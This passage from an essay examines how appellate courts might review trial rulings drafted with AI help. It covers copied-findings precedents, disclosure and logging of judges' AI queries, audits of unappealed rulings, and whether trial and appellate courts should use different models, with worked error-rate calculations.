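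The judges then reviewed the findings in the ordinary way and dismissed the claims against four of the five defendants. For example, the trial judge had blamed the nurse for reacting too slowly, although the evidence showed that nobody could have delivered the boy in time to prevent the injury. Ordinary review let the judges correct such mistakes without putting the family through the new trial that a strict rule against copying would have required.

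### How far the comparison with AI carries

An AI draft deserves more trust than a lawyer's in one respect, because a model has no client. LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015), which collects decisions on copied findings, cites a 1977 case in which a federal appellate court viewed such findings more critically because they were not the work of a "disinterested mind". But it is hard to predict which side a model's mistakes will favor. A lawyer's bias is easier to check, since everyone knows which side wrote the draft and the opponent knows where to look for exaggeration.

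A copied brief also leaves evidence that a model's draft does not. Anyone could count the 321 paragraphs because the family's submissions were in the file. In another case that LLRX collects, a judge adopted about 54 of the 55 pages of a party's brief, including typing errors. The appellate judges concluded from 94 changes that the trial judge had read the brief, but they still ruled the findings inadequate. If a court deletes the AI draft, nobody can check how much the judge changed.

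The most important difference is who reviews the draft. A court that checks an AI-assisted ruling with the model that helped write it is doing something close to asking lawyers for a neutral memo on whether paragraphs they wrote are right. The appellate judges in Canada didn't ask the family's lawyers for such a memo.

*Cojocaru* also bears on disclosure. In the decision, much of which is reprinted in Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn’t Wrong of Itself* (2013), Chief Justice McLachlin reasons that naming the source of copied text doesn't show whether the judge thought about it. A note saying that a judge used AI doesn't show this either, but it does let the appellate judges avoid the same tool, a purpose that didn't arise in *Cojocaru*.

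Some courts have tried a standard between full deference and none. In *Cormier v. Carty* (1980), Massachusetts's highest court held that copied findings can stand but deserve stricter scrutiny if they lack a "badge of personal analysis". Mississippi also gave copied findings less deference until its highest court abandoned the practice in 2011, according to Better Chancery Practice Blog's *A Bluewater Bravo* (2016). Connecticut's highest court also rejected reduced deference, reasoning that conscientious appellate judges will check the record anyway.

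The Massachusetts approach suits AI better than automatic de novo review. It depends on what appellate judges can see in the ruling, such as findings that cite no testimony or ignore the loser's main witness, so it works without disclosure and doesn't penalize judges who disclose that they used AI. Its weakness is that current models can imitate a judge's own analysis very well, with references to the transcript and a fair account of both sides.

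### Keeping the questions and answers

James Mixon, who manages attorneys at a California appellate court, proposes in *The invisible co-judge* (2025) that when AI informs a judge's reasoning, the judge should disclose the questions asked and the answers received, not just the fact that AI was used. Such a record would help most with omissions. If a search returned six cases and missed the controlling one, appellate judges could see what the trial judge received and repeat the search elsewhere.

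Ordinary chatbots are poorly suited to this because, as Nielsen and colleagues point out, they show one final answer from one model and don't show how much its answers vary. Nielsen and colleagues describe existing open-source software that archives answers and helps users compare many of them. A judge could then see, for example, that a model read a clause one way seven times and another way three times. Ho and Martin would also record the model and its version, because an update can make a result impossible to reproduce.

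Storing the text would cost little, but the loss of privacy could do serious harm. Judges test ideas they later reject, and a losing party who learned that the judge had asked for "the best reasons to rule against the plaintiff" would probably feature the question prominently in the appeal. Judges might then ask such questions on a personal phone, where there is no court record. A narrower rule would preserve searches and summaries of evidence but not discussions of drafts. Appellate judges should also read the case before opening the record of AI use, or the model's earlier answer may influence them as well.

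### Deciding before asking the AI

Schlegel (2025), in *AI in Chambers*, sets out a ten-step routine for appellate judges. In the first step, the judge's office works without generative AI. It reads the briefs and the record, lists the errors the losing party claims, does preliminary research and settles the direction of the review. A model is used only after this, to prepare a neutral memo without conclusions. Later steps include keeping a log of the model's mistakes and having a person check every factual statement against the record.

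The first step takes much of the time AI could have saved. It also doesn't guarantee an independent view, because the judge has already read the trial court's ruling. A judge who has made up her mind can use the model to find support for her decision, as judges in Shenzhen did.

The routine would be more useful if judges wrote down their provisional views. A judge who recorded "reverse" before opening the tool and voted to affirm after using it could check whether a real argument or just a fluent summary had caused the change. Over a few hundred appeals, a court could learn whether its tool mostly moved judges towards the rulings under review.

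### A different model on appeal, or none

Appellate judges could use a different model from the trial judge's, but leading models share many errors. By the estimate given earlier, a second model would catch only about 40% of the first one's mistakes. The court would also have to keep track of which model the trial judge used.

Appellate judges who use no AI avoid these problems but lose the tool's help with every other kind of mistake. The three judges on a panel can use different approaches. In the earlier example, a judge researching independently found three-quarters of the controlling cases that the tool had missed. If all three judges do this, and their chances of success are independent, the panel finds about 98% of the missed cases. Having just one judge do it therefore provides most of the benefit with a third of the work.

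That judge would have to do real research, and on a busy court the job may go to whoever is writing the opinion or not get done. Some variety may survive without a rule, at least for a while. Thomson Reuters reports that Schlegel cautions against every judge adopting AI at once.

### Asking the tool to argue against the ruling

As part of Schlegel's routine, the judge asks the model for the strongest argument for the trial court's ruling, then tells it to take the opposite side and give the best counterargument. Any appellate judge could do this within minutes. It could counteract judges' tendency to affirm, and would help most in appeals by people without lawyers, whose briefs may miss their best point.

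However, a model can produce a counterargument to almost any ruling, including a correct one. Suppose that in 1,000 appeals it makes a persuasive case against 60 of 100 wrong rulings and 180 of 900 correct ones. Only one in four of its persuasive objections would then be sound. Telling the model to argue harder also won't help if its search can't find the controlling case.

Judges can reduce the first problem by asking the model for something they can check, such as every page of testimony that contradicts a finding. If the model raises a new legal argument that could decide the appeal, fairness requires letting both sides answer it, which would also test the argument.

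### Auditing rulings that nobody appealed

None of the proposals so far would lead to the review of a wrong ruling that the losing party did not appeal. A court system could turn the independent re-examination of random rulings, proposed earlier as research, into a yearly audit. If two people each spent eight hours on each of 600 rulings, the audit would take 9,600 hours, or about a year's work for five full-time reviewers. The sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a mistake that occurs in one ruling in 200. Reviewers would still have to recognise the mistake, and a record of the judge's searches would help them trace it to a tool.

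The hardest question is what to do about the parties when an audit finds that one of them wrongly lost. Most audits would finish long after the usual 30-day deadline for appealing an American federal civil case. The court would then have to either reopen the case, depriving the winner of a final result, or knowingly leave the error uncorrected. Reviewers could finish within the 30 days and send their findings to both sides, but the court would then be helping one party appeal.

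Judges may also see audits as a threat to their independence. Publishing only totals for each tool and type of mistake would reduce that risk and give a court the information it needs to decide whether to keep a product.

### A court-run system for comparing models

Ho and Martin want the judiciary to run its own secure "playground", and theirs is the proposal closest to being ready for use. Judges would put the same research question to models from several companies, inspect the sources and intermediate steps, and compare the answers with conventional research and known outcomes. The courts would control the logins and records, and could begin with public documents only. Contracts would forbid vendors from keeping judges' questions or training on them, and would require vendors to give notice of important changes to a model.

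Stanford built its version by lightly modifying free software, and runs it with one or two full-time engineers, a part-time employee and some contractors. A court system could use the same set-up to measure which errors its trial and appellate tools share, although Ho and Martin don't propose this.

The playground would be for learning, and it wouldn't stop trial and appellate courts from using the same AI tools in a real case. Ho and Martin want judges and clerks to meet regularly and share the methods that work, and they favour buying models for the whole judiciary at once. Judges at both levels could end up preferring the same model and questioning it in the same way. But the meetings would also spread knowledge of the model's failures, so they could help or harm appellate review.

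### The case for the best tool at both levels

Some judges and administrators may reasonably think it is a mistake to deliberately give trial and appellate courts different tools. If one tool is clearly better, giving the appellate court another means giving it a worse one. The earlier calculation supports this view, since a shared tool that cut each court's error rate from 10% to 4% left far fewer wrong rulings than two independent courts without AI.

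Good tools can also find what able people miss. In 2010 Justice Stephen Breyer attached a 43-page appendix to a dissent, listing federal officials whom the president could remove only for good cause. Ho and Martin describe a research system from Stanford that repeated the survey in under an hour, finding 93% of the officials on Breyer's list and at least eight more who plausibly belonged there. One was the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose protection from removal the Supreme Court struck down about a decade later. An appellate court that gave up such a system to preserve its independence could miss a great deal.

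Using a different tool on appeal helps only if it is nearly as good as the trial court's. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the trial court's tool is wrong 4% of the time, and losing parties appeal 20 of the 40 wrong rulings and 160 of the 960 right ones. Suppose judges at both levels adopt their tools' answers, and the second tool's errors have a correlation of 0.56 with the first tool's, as leading models' errors did in one test.

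| Appellate court's tool | Its error rate | Wrong rulings left |
|---|---|---|
| Same tool as the trial court, r = 0.8 | 4% | 37.4 |
| Different tool, r = 0.56 | 4% | 34.4 |
| Different tool, r = 0.56 | 5% | 37.0 |
| Different tool, r = 0.56 | 6% | 39.5 |

One extra percentage point of error uses up nearly all the benefit of a separate tool, and two points make it worse than sharing.

But the appellate court can keep the best tool and use the second one to flag rulings that need a closer look. In the last row of the table, the second tool would disagree with the trial court in about 11 of the 180 appeals. If the judges researched those 11 themselves, got nine in ten right and affirmed the rulings in all the other appeals, about 35 wrong rulings would remain, fewer than with the best tool alone. Both tools would still miss the mistake in 14 of the 20 wrong rulings under appeal, and those would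 be corrected only if a lawyer or judge found the mistake some other way.
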